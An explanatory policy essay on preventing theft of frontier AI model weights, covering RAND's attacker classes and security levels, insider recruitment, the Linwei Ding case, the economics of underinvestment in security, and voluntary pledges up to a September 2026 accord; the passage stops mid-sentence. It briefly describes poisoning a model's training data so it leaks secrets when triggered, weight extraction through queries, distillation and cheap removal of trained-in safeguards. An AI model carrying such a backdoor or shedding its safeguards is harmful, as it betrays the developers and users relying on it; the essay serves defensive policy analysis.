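# Voluntary pledges, security labels and light regulation against the theft of AI models

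## What can be stolen, who might take it, and what a rule must supply

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Together with a comparatively small amount of code, they are enough to run the model. They are stored in files, and a hacker, a foreign intelligence service or an employee who copies these files can use the model without its maker's safeguards, monitoring or consent. Security specialists use the word exfiltration for copying data out of a protected system without permission.

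Governments have mostly responded to the risk of AI model theft with light measures. They have collected voluntary pledges from frontier developers (companies that build models at or near the limit of current capability), published codes of practice, backed security labels for products, and passed laws under which companies describe their own precautions. How much these measures help depends on what can be stolen and who is trying to steal it.

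### Why a copy is enough

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organisation that interviewed more than thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND singles out the weights because everything expensive about a model goes into producing them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting the data and know-how. Anyone rebuilding such a model from nothing would need the same money, data and know-how again.

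To run the model, someone who already has the file needs only computing power and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would buy roughly 16 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 figures and the models have changed since, but the file is still worth stealing because a model costs far more to make than to run.

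A developer has other secrets too, such as its training methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare the theft of such secrets with the theft of weights in a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. A stolen training method may be worth more in the long run, because it improves every model the thief builds afterwards, but it is of little use to anyone without chips, data and engineers. A stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", because the thief can run it or train it further for their own purposes without doing any research.

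The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes them easier to monitor than an idea an engineer can remember, and most staff who use the model never need to read the whole file. For these reasons, RAND considers weights easier to protect than architecture or training data. However, sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes only a little over two hours.

Nobody can undo the theft of a model. A developer that serves its model over the internet can watch for abuse, close accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a stolen copy. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined Chinese models that anyone may download. A company can adapt such a model, rename it and build it into other products, and the committees judged that tracing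 the resulting versions is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. A stolen model that got into circulation would be just as hard to trace. The safeguards trained into it would not last long either. For one model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the committees put the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars in computing.

The thief's lead does fade. According to the same report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest downloadable model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. So in that one field, even perfect secrecy for the weights of Mythos Preview would have delayed others by only about five months. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it, such as how many software flaws they patch.

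### Theft, distillation and open release

Theft in the strict sense means taking the file that contains a model's weights. Public debate often confuses it with distillation, in which a rival sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The rival never obtains the weights and ends up with an imitation, which may be good or bad. The House committees report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this to American models on a large scale, using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks that hide the traffic's origin.

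The distinction matters for policy because the defences barely overlap. A company fights distillation by checking who its customers are and limiting what they can ask. Those measures do not stop an engineer with access to the weights from stealing them, and securing the weights does not prevent distillation.

In an open release, the developer publishes the weights on purpose. As RAND points out, guarding particular copies then no longer has any value, so any decision about whether the model is too risky to release has to come before publication.

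Every answer a model gives carries a little information about its weights, and in principle somebody could reconstruct the weights from enough answers. Researchers have recovered a small part of the weights of several OpenAI models this way, using ordinary customer access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether it could work for a whole model, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

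### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attackers by the size of the operation they can mount, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough upper size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
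| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money and far more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge |

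The levels describe outcomes. A system is at SL3 if it can "likely" thwart the attackers in that row, and RAND lists many measures for each level that experts think would get a company there. The wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to hold off most top-priority operations.

The steps are also very uneven. An SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-sized operations every year, so a company with one of the best models in the world should probably assume that it could be a target.

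RAND counted 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software to a military takeover of the building. Its experts judged eight of them feasible for states but not for less capable attackers. Many of the others are cheap. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer sells for $180. Spending on defenses against one kind of route doesn't protect against another. A company may fix every vulnerability in its network and still lose the weights because a backup copy sits on an unmonitored server.

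### Insiders

An insider threat is harm done through people or accounts with legitimate access. RAND's definition of SL2 leaves insiders out, though RAND says they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. So a company could truthfully announce that it had reached SL2 without having any particular protection against its own staff.

Some insiders mean harm because they hold a grudge, want money or believe in a cause. According to RAND, intelligence services can also recruit employees without revealing who they are, so an employee may never learn whom they worked for. The recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness when approaching someone who thinks the company should be more open, or offer someone who thinks AI is moving too fast a plan that would supposedly slow it down.

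Other insiders act under pressure. A recruiter may threaten an employee or their family, and states have the most leverage of this kind. More subtly, a recruiter may ask for a small favour, such as copying one harmless file, then tell the employee that this was a serious offence and threaten to report it unless the favours continue. Patient intelligence services can also train someone first and then have them apply for the job.

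RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to carelessness. People leave training files lying around or make a temporary copy and forget it. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and backups of employees' computers, because an access link gave more permission than intended. Even if that data included no model weights, frontier models are stored at that scale, so a similar mistake could expose one.

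AI agents that hold company credentials are now another kind of insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal tools such as coding assistants may show restricted material to unauthorized staff, and that an attacker could poison a model's training data so that it leaks secrets when triggered.

### What the public record holds

Few thefts of weights are known. In 2024, RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited press reports on a language model from Meta, which appeared online in March 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to five companies on 30 September 2026 to ask for data, which suggests that the public record contains little.

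The best-documented theft from a frontier developer was of information about chips and software, and no one has reported that it included model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account on Google's cloud service between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that ties thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During the same months he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded all the material to his own computer. According to NDTV Profit's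 *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he was pitching his venture in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and restitution of more than $189,000. Each remaining count carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard range for the sentence was zero to six months, which the judge exceeded. Ding is appealing, and the State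 Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding used the access his job gave him to copy Google's files for most of a year, without a team or any zero-days (software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about). On RAND's scale, he is the kind of threat that SL3 is meant to stop. The case also shows the limits of criminal law. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, nearly two years after the first uploads, and could try him because he was within reach of an American court. They did not charge Google, which cooperated with them. A trade-secret prosecution punishes the thief but does not set a standard for how well the victim must guard its property.

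### Why a thin record is weak evidence of safety

Weights may be less safe than all this suggests, because stealing a file leaves the original in place and the owner may notice nothing. RAND says that most long-running intrusions by capable groups last for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. An earlier RAND study found that after an exploit developer discovered a zero-day, a median of five years passed before an outsider detected it.

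Suppose that, if someone had stolen a given model, the public would have heard about it by now with probability *d*. Hearing nothing then multiplies the odds that a theft took place by 1 − *d*. For a hobbyist who would post the file online for fame, *d* might be 0.9, so hearing nothing cuts the odds tenfold. For a state intelligence service that would run the model quietly in its own data centre, *d* might be 0.1, which cuts the odds by only a tenth. These values are invented, but the two kinds of thief do differ in how likely the public is to hear of a theft. The thin public record is therefore decent evidence that leading models have not been leaking to people who would publicise them, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about intelligence services.

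Another possible reason for the silence is that a rival who can get much of a model's ability by distilling it through fraudulent accounts has less need to break in. If so, break-ins could become more common when developers get better at blocking distillation.

### Authority, requirements, verification, enforcement

RAND says its security levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They describe how strong a defence is, but not who makes a company build it. A compliance regime is a lasting arrangement that sets security requirements, checks that companies meet them and acts when they don't. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that they depend on four elements. Regimes in which one of the four was weak had more security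 gaps and less compliance.

First, a body needs the authority to set rules for developers, whether that authority comes from a statute, a purchasing contract or an agreement among the companies themselves. To use it, the body also needs money and people who understand the subject.

Requirements specify what a company must protect and how well. They can prescribe particular measures, such as a cap on the number of staff who can access the weights, or set a result the company must achieve, such as withstanding the attackers in the SL3 row. A duty to take "reasonable" care is also a requirement, though a company and its regulator may interpret it very differently.

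Verification lets outsiders check whether a company complies. The weakest form is attestation, the company's own signed statement. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks the company, and a government can go further by inspecting in person or sending its own specialists to try to break in. Verification is especially important for model weights because a company can have its weights stolen without knowing it, and so cannot vouch for its own record.

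Enforcement means that a company faces consequences for failing to meet a rule, such as an order to fix the problem, a fine, the loss of a contract, or a suspension of operations. Without enforcement, a company could sign a promise to reach SL4, fall short, and suffer only some damage to its reputation, and only if somebody found out.

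## Why a company may spend too little on protecting its model

A government needs security rules only if companies would otherwise protect their models too little. There is a decent argument that they would protect them well enough.

### The case that self-interest is enough

Even without regulation, a frontier developer has a reason to protect its model's weights, because they are among the most valuable things it owns and it is the first to suffer if somebody takes them. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors about state-backed hackers, spies who might get hired under a false identity, and employees who might come under pressure to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion.

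Mitch and colleagues note that many frontier developers have the money and engineers to secure themselves without government help. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi. People who talk of a "market failure" in cybersecurity also don't always explain what it is. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticizes the 2010 book *Cyber War* for mentioning such a failure only in passing, without explaining it.

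A company that wants to keep its model secret may still fail to do so. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. China still stole many of the plans, partly by targeting the less secure of the many companies involved. A company may also spend too little on security because its own loss from a theft could be only a small part of the total loss.

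### Losses that fall on other people

If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the cost. Economists call a cost to outsiders an externality. Mitch and colleagues found that the American rules on chemical plants and nuclear reactors exist partly because a firm may have too little reason to prevent a security failure that would hurt the public more than the firm.

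The company's own loss could be modest. It still has the original file, and an intelligence service that quietly runs a copy takes none of its customers. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never find out about the theft. In that case, he writes, the theft could harm users and national security without directly harming the company's finances or reputation.

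Lawsuits could make the company pay for some of the harm its stolen model does to others, but the victims would have to learn that a stolen model was involved and prove whose it was. Insurance could also help, because an insurer that expected to pay for such harm would charge a poorly protected company higher premiums. But Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, could cover.

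Some of the loss also falls on competitors. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. So when one company protects its model, its rivals share the benefit without paying for it.

One company's defences can also harm other companies by diverting attacks to them, a spillover that *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* examines. A thief who would accept any leading model will try the easiest target, so each company has a selfish reason to be better protected than the others. But if the others are poorly protected, a company can achieve that with weak security.

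### Why a race makes it worse

Good security takes time as well as money. If a company lets fewer employees access the model's weights, some of its research will take longer. Brundage argues that a company that sharply tightens its security on its own will slow both its research and its products, while its rivals continue as before.

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues built a simple model of competition to develop AI, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. Each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chances of winning the race, but there may be a disaster if the winner has cut too much. Each cut gives the others a reason to cut as well, so safety falls among all of them. The model is about unsafe AI in general, but a company has the same incentive to cut security measures that slow its research.

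A company may also be tempted to spend too little on security because protective measures delay its work now, while a theft may be years away, if it happens at all. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game with a similar problem, in which companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The unsafe choice always has the higher payoff in that round, whatever the rival does, but the harm comes later, from a risk that builds up over the whole race.

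It is hard to say how much this affects real companies. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier labs who said the approach to safety and security was lax because of a wish not to slow down. According to thezvi's reading of its filing, Anthropic won't slow its development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. That fits the race argument, although it concerns the pace of development rather than security itself.

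Sources also disagree about how better security would affect the AI race. ailabwatch, a blog that follows the companies' safety practices, argues that if rivals can immediately steal a model that speeds up AI research, its developer can't put much effort into safety without being overtaken. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that security could have the opposite effect between states, because if nobody can steal the winner's model, the winner gains more and the loser is worse off, so both sides race harder. Neither argument is backed by measurements. Both bear on how much security is good for the world, but a company still has a reason to spend too little on it while its rivals do the same.

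### The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard way to work out how much a firm should spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Call the spending *z*, the chance of a breach at that spending *S*(*z*), and the firm's own loss from a breach *L*. The firm picks the *z* that makes its total expected cost as small as possible:

*S*(*z*) × *L* + *z*

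More spending on security lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should stop when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by just one dollar. It will always leave some risk in place, because removing the last of that risk would cost more than the losses it would prevent.

Gordon and Loeb tried two families of curves for *S*(*z*). For both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the extra protection, and it is often far lower. For the simplest curve in the first family, which the example below uses, the limit is 25%.

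According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain-language guide to the model, mathematicians have extended the rule to many other curves, but it can fail when their assumptions don't hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves for which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss, or 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. He also saw no reason to assume that either of the original families of curves describes any real system.

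In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou extended their model to include losses outside the firm. The firm still minimises its own expected cost, but the best level of spending for society depends on everyone's losses, including the firm's. For the standard curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach, that level is at most 37% of the total expected loss.

### An example with assumed numbers

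Suppose that the chance of theft is 10% if a company adds no protection, and that it falls with spending like this, with *z* in millions of dollars:

*S*(*z*) = 0.1 / (1 + 0.05*z*)

Suppose also that a theft would cost the company $10 billion and society, including the company, $100 billion. All these numbers are invented. With the loss *L* also in millions, the best spending *z* satisfies 1 + 0.05*z* = √(0.005*L*). For the company's own loss, the right-hand side is √50, or about 7.07, so the best spending is about $121 million.

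| What the company counts | Loss from a theft | Best spending | Chance of theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own loss | $10 billion | $121 million | 1.4% |
| Its own loss and a $1 million fine | $10.001 billion | About $7,000 more | 1.4% |
| Its own loss and a $1.5 billion fine | $11.5 billion | About $10 million more | 1.3% |
| Everybody's loss | $100 billion | $427 million | 0.45% |

So even a company that calculates perfectly and takes its time spends less than a third of what would be best for society. Spending the other $306 million would cut society's expected loss by about $967 million, but the company doesn't spend it because most of that gain would go to other people. It could easily afford the full $427 million, which is about a third of one percent of what Anthropic had on hand in June.

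The same calculation can include the race between AI companies. Suppose that each dollar spent on security also costs the company another dollar because it falls behind its rivals. The best amount for it to spend then drops from $121 million to $80 million, and the chance of theft rises to 2%. If all its rivals had to take the same measures, no company would fall behind and this extra cost would mostly disappear. Mitch and colleagues make the same point about common standards, which ease competitive pressure if firms trust that their peers must meet them too.

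### What a fine would do

The fines in the table have little effect because the company pays them only if a theft happens, which it already considers unlikely. To raise spending to $427 million, a fine on theft would have to be $90 billion, equal to the entire outside loss. Even that would be enough only if the authorities found out about every theft.

In practice, fines usually punish a company for breaking a duty, whether or not anything is stolen. A much smaller fine can then be effective, if the duty is the right one. Suppose that a law required the protections that cost $427million. Complying would leave the company about $209 million worse off, after allowing for its own lower risk of theft. A fine slightly above $209 million would be enough if inspectors were certain to catch a company that fell short, but it would have to be about $2.1 billion if they caught only one such company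 in ten. A fine for failing to publish a document, however, gives the company no reason to do more than publish it.

### Where the model fails

Nobody knows the probabilities, and Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for estimating them. Yet the company's best spending depends heavily on them. It falls from $121 million to about $25 million if the chance of theft without extra protection is 1% instead of 10%, and rises to about $296 million if the chance is 50%. The public record of thefts isn't enough to determine which probability is right, especially for theft by intelligence services, so a company that would prefer to spend less can find a guess to justify it.

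Gordon and Loeb also meant their model for ordinary business losses. They explicitly excluded national assets and catastrophes, where it no longer makes sense to treat a small chance of a huge loss like a small loss that is certain. A more cautious decision-maker would spend more, so the example may understate how much spending society should want.

The model also treats the threat as fixed, although attackers respond to defences. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender and an attacker both invest in AI. The more the defender invests, the more defence the attacker's tools can wear down, so the attacker gains more from investing too. A company facing such an attacker gets less safety for its money than it would if the threat were fixed.

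The most serious problem for model weights is probably that some protection does little until there is enough of it. Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar spent on security helps a bit, but they accept that this is a simplification and that a firm facing a large enough fixed cost should invest nothing. ailabwatch argues that a company can't start operating at SL5, the security level meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, on the day it needs to.

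In another invented case, a company faces a 10% chance that a state service will steal its model. Spending less than $2 billion on protection doesn't reduce that risk, but spending $2 billion cuts it to 1%. The protection is worth $9 billion to society but only $900 million to the company, so the company spends nothing on it. A $1.5 billion fine on the company if the model is stolen raises that value to about $1.04 billion, which is still too little to justify the spending. Only a fine above roughly $12 billion would make the protection worth buying. The smaller fine has no effect here, though it would look slightly useful on a gradual curve, where each extra dollar of protection lowers the risk a little.

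### Which part of the sum each instrument changes

Mitch and colleagues describe security regimes as combinations of carrots and sticks that change a firm's calculation. One carrot is access to government contracts. The protection in the last example costs $2 billion and saves the company $900 million in expected losses, so the company would pay for it if it also brought in more than $1.1 billion from contracts open only to well-protected firms. Fines for breaching security duties raise the expected cost of weak protection, in proportion to the chance that an inspector notices the breach. Security labels are supposed to reward good protection through higher sales, which requires that buyers can tell good security from bad.

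Voluntary pledges work mainly through reputation. A company that has promised to protect its weights has more to lose if it fails.

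## Pledges to governments and voluntary model reviews

A pledge puts a company's reputation at risk only if others can find out that the company broke it. In the earlier invented example, the protection that would be best for society leaves the company about $209 million worse off. Suppose the company pledges to provide that protection and would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught if it didn't. The pledge would then change its decision only if getting caught would cost it more than about $4.2 billion in lost customers, staff and goodwill. A publicly known theft would hurt the company's reputation with or without a pledge, so only the additional damage from having broken the pledge counts towards that sum.

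Pledges are voluntary, so each company can refuse any term it dislikes, and the terms tend to be things companies already do or don't mind doing. Sometimes the companies also write the first draft. When six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said their leaders had drafted the list of principles, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

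Pledges have advantages over laws. A president can collect signatures without waiting for Congress. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies can try different ways of keeping a promise, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and follow one policy in many countries. A pledge might also ease the race between developers, but only if each company believes its rivals are keeping their word, and a signature alone is weak evidence of that.

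### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The third commitment is the one about theft. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* gives it the heading "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

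The text under the heading contains three fairly concrete promises. A company will limit access to the weights "to those whose job function requires it", set up a "robust insider threat detection program", and store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". These are sensible requests, and the attention to insiders is welcome because RAND's definition of SL2 leaves them out.

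None of the three has a measurable standard. A company decides for itself whose job requires access, which could be thirty people or three thousand. The text does not specify which attackers an "appropriately secure" environment should withstand, so a company could claim success whether it prepared for amateurs or for foreign intelligence services. The insider programme must be "consistent with" the protection a company gives its other most valuable secrets, so the standard depends on each company's existing practices. Google's protection for its chip designs, for example, did not stop Linwei Ding from copying them for most of a year, yet a company that protected its weights equally well would arguably keep this part of the promise.

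The commitments are also narrow in scope. In the final wording, those that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". Taken literally, this covers only a company's next model, and only until that model becomes the company's most advanced. According to Wang and colleagues, the July 2023 version instead covered models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else the industry had released.

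The third commitment also covers only *unreleased* weights. It makes sense to exclude weights that a company has published for anyone to download, but the term is unclear for a model that customers can use over the internet while its weights stay secret. A generous reader would call those weights unreleased, while a company's lawyer could argue that the company released the model on the day it went on sale. The distinction doesn't matter to a thief, because the weights are worth about as much the day after the launch as the day before.

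The document provides no way to check whether the companies keep their commitments and no penalty if they don't. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues note, that did not undo the commitments.

### What the signers disclosed

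Wang and colleagues tried to determine whether the 16 signers had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the pledge, and scored every company on every indicator, for a total of 480 judgments. A company got a point only if material it had published itself by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

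The average company scored 54% overall. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed last, came bottom with 13.3%. Of all eight commitments, the one on weight security had the lowest average, at 17%. Its three indicators follow the three promises in the text, and only five companies scored any points:

| Company | Secure environment for the weights | Insider-threat detection programme | Access limited to staff who need it | Score |
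| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No evidence | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No evidence | Yes | 66.7% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No evidence | Yes | 66.7% |
| Amazon | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | 33.3% |
| Google | No evidence | No evidence | Yes | 33.3% |

The other eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme.

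The paper also gives a second average for weight security, 22.9%, probably because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among the companies with zero points, but the score sheet in the longer version of the paper gives it all three. The five companies in the table have eight of a possible 48 points, or 17%, and three more for Palantir would raise the average to 22.9%. Weight security ranks last with either figure.

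The zeros for eleven companies mean that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the companies left their weights unprotected. Some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own, and Meta was publishing the weights of its leading models at the time, so it had less to protect. The gaps in the table are also odd, since Anthropic probably restricted which employees could read its weights and OpenAI probably had someone looking for spies.

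The points are also weak evidence of security. OpenAI and Microsoft earned theirs by stating that they had a secure research environment and a procedure for controlling access, and the researchers had no way to test whether the environment would stop anyone. A score of 66.7% therefore doesn't mean that a company was two-thirds of the way to good security.

A company may have excellent security for reasons unrelated to the pledge. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0% across all the commitments, against 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Measuring the pledge's effect would require data on what the companies were doing before they signed, which nobody collected.

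### Whether secrecy explains the low scores

A company may have good reason to say little about its security, because publishing which software monitors its servers or how it screens employees would help people trying to get past those measures. The signers had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, so a prudent company could keep every promise about model weights and still score zero.

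Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could undermine it. They reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so other companies could presumably disclose as much without endangering themselves. This seems right, within limits, because an intelligence service learns almost nothing from hearing that a frontier developer has an insider-threat programme. It would have assumed so already.

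Secrecy also can't explain the second-lowest score, which was on the fourth commitment, to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws. Bounties only work if outsiders know about them, yet the companies averaged only 34.4%, and eight scored zero. Some companies probably said nothing about weights just because nobody had asked them to report.

Disclosing that a programme exists may give attackers almost no useful information, but the public learns almost nothing from it either. To judge whether the programme works, somebody has to see the parts that a company is right to keep secret. An inspector or auditor bound to confidentiality could do that, but the 2023 commitments did not provide for one.

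The paper ends with three recommendations. First, each commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. For weights, that could mean a limit on how many people can copy the file, or a requirement that outside testers imitating a given class of attacker fail to break in. Second, commitments should fit what each company does, so that firms that barely build models are not asked to guard model weights. The White House had already done something like this in a 2024 pledge on sexual abuse images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. Third, companies should report regularly on what they have done about each promise, for example six months after signing. Anthropic already kept a web page that matched its commitments to its actions, and the researchers cited it as a good example but did not treat it as proof that Anthropic had met their standard.

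### Seoul and Secure by Design

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. This was an improvement on 2023, because the White House commitments did not cover models held by foreign developers such as Mistral and Naver.

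On theft, though, the Seoul text repeats the American promise almost word for word, including the phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights". It adds a promise by each company to publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply at each level of model capability. The security standard therefore depends on what each company chooses to write. Signers may withhold details that would increase risk, but should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments "as appropriate". This is a sensible answer to the secrecy problem, but it leaves each company to judge what is appropriate.

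The Secure by Design pledge, which America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched the same month, has a different purpose. It is for companies that sell business software, and signers promised to work towards seven goals within a year. The goals include getting more customers to log in with a second proof of identity, reducing the use of default passwords, making at least one class of software flaw measurably rarer and helping customers collect evidence of break-ins.

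Several of these goals are better drafted than anything in the AI pledges. A software company can count how many customers use a second login step before and after it signs, and an outsider can see whether a product still comes with a default password. But the pledge covers the products a company sells, so a frontier developer could meet all seven goals and still keep its weights on a badly protected server. The developer would benefit indirectly, because it also buys software, and safer products would close off some of the easier routes into its network. That helps mostly against attackers at the lower end of RAND's scale, and very little against a bribed engineer.

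### Executive Order 14409 and federal model testing

The federal government can also learn about a model by testing it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let staff at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, assess their models directly for risks. Of the 16 companies that signed the White House pledges, Wang and colleagues gave only these two the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

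President Trump created a larger voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified testing process and a framework for early government access to models. The process measures how good AI models are at hacking and related work, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying and code-breaking agency, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, so that those partners can use it to strengthen the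 defences of critical infrastructure.

Participation is optional under the order, which states that nothing in the section creates a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The order also gives the agencies no power to delay a release.

The order's opening section makes it federal policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but its section on frontier models contains no measure for checking how developers guard their weights. The only security conditions there concern the government's access to a covered model, which is subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These conditions are important because each additional place that holds a model, or an account with access to it, gives thieves another target. However,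 a model could still be poorly protected at the company that built it, even if it were perfectly secure during its month with the government.

A test shortly before release is also poorly timed to address theft, because the weights have by then been on the developer's own machines for some time, possibly months. The order's section on crime covers people who use AI to break into computers, so it too is mostly about what models can do.

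Tests of what a model can do still help prevent theft, because they show which weights would be most dangerous if stolen. A government could require stronger protection for any model that crossed the threshold, but the order doesn't. This is a missed opportunity, because the scheme gives developers a confidential channel to the NSA, which they could use to discuss their defences without publishing them. Government agencies could also contribute to those defences, for example by sharing intelligence about attackers and helping to vet staff.

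Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August 2026 to end the confusion over how the government would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the resulting rulebook, which annoyed smaller developers. Classifying the hacking tests makes sense, but it's harder to see why the public shouldn't know what companies have agreed to do. Outsiders could at least read the 2023 commitments and complain that they were vague. Even if the August framework contains a good rule on protecting weights, nobody outside the arrangement can hold a company to it.

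### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document, with the heads of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, did not sign this time. Their absence matters more for theft than for most other risks because they run large cloud services, and a developer that rents computing power keeps its weights on another company's machines.

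The accord has four layers, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company will:

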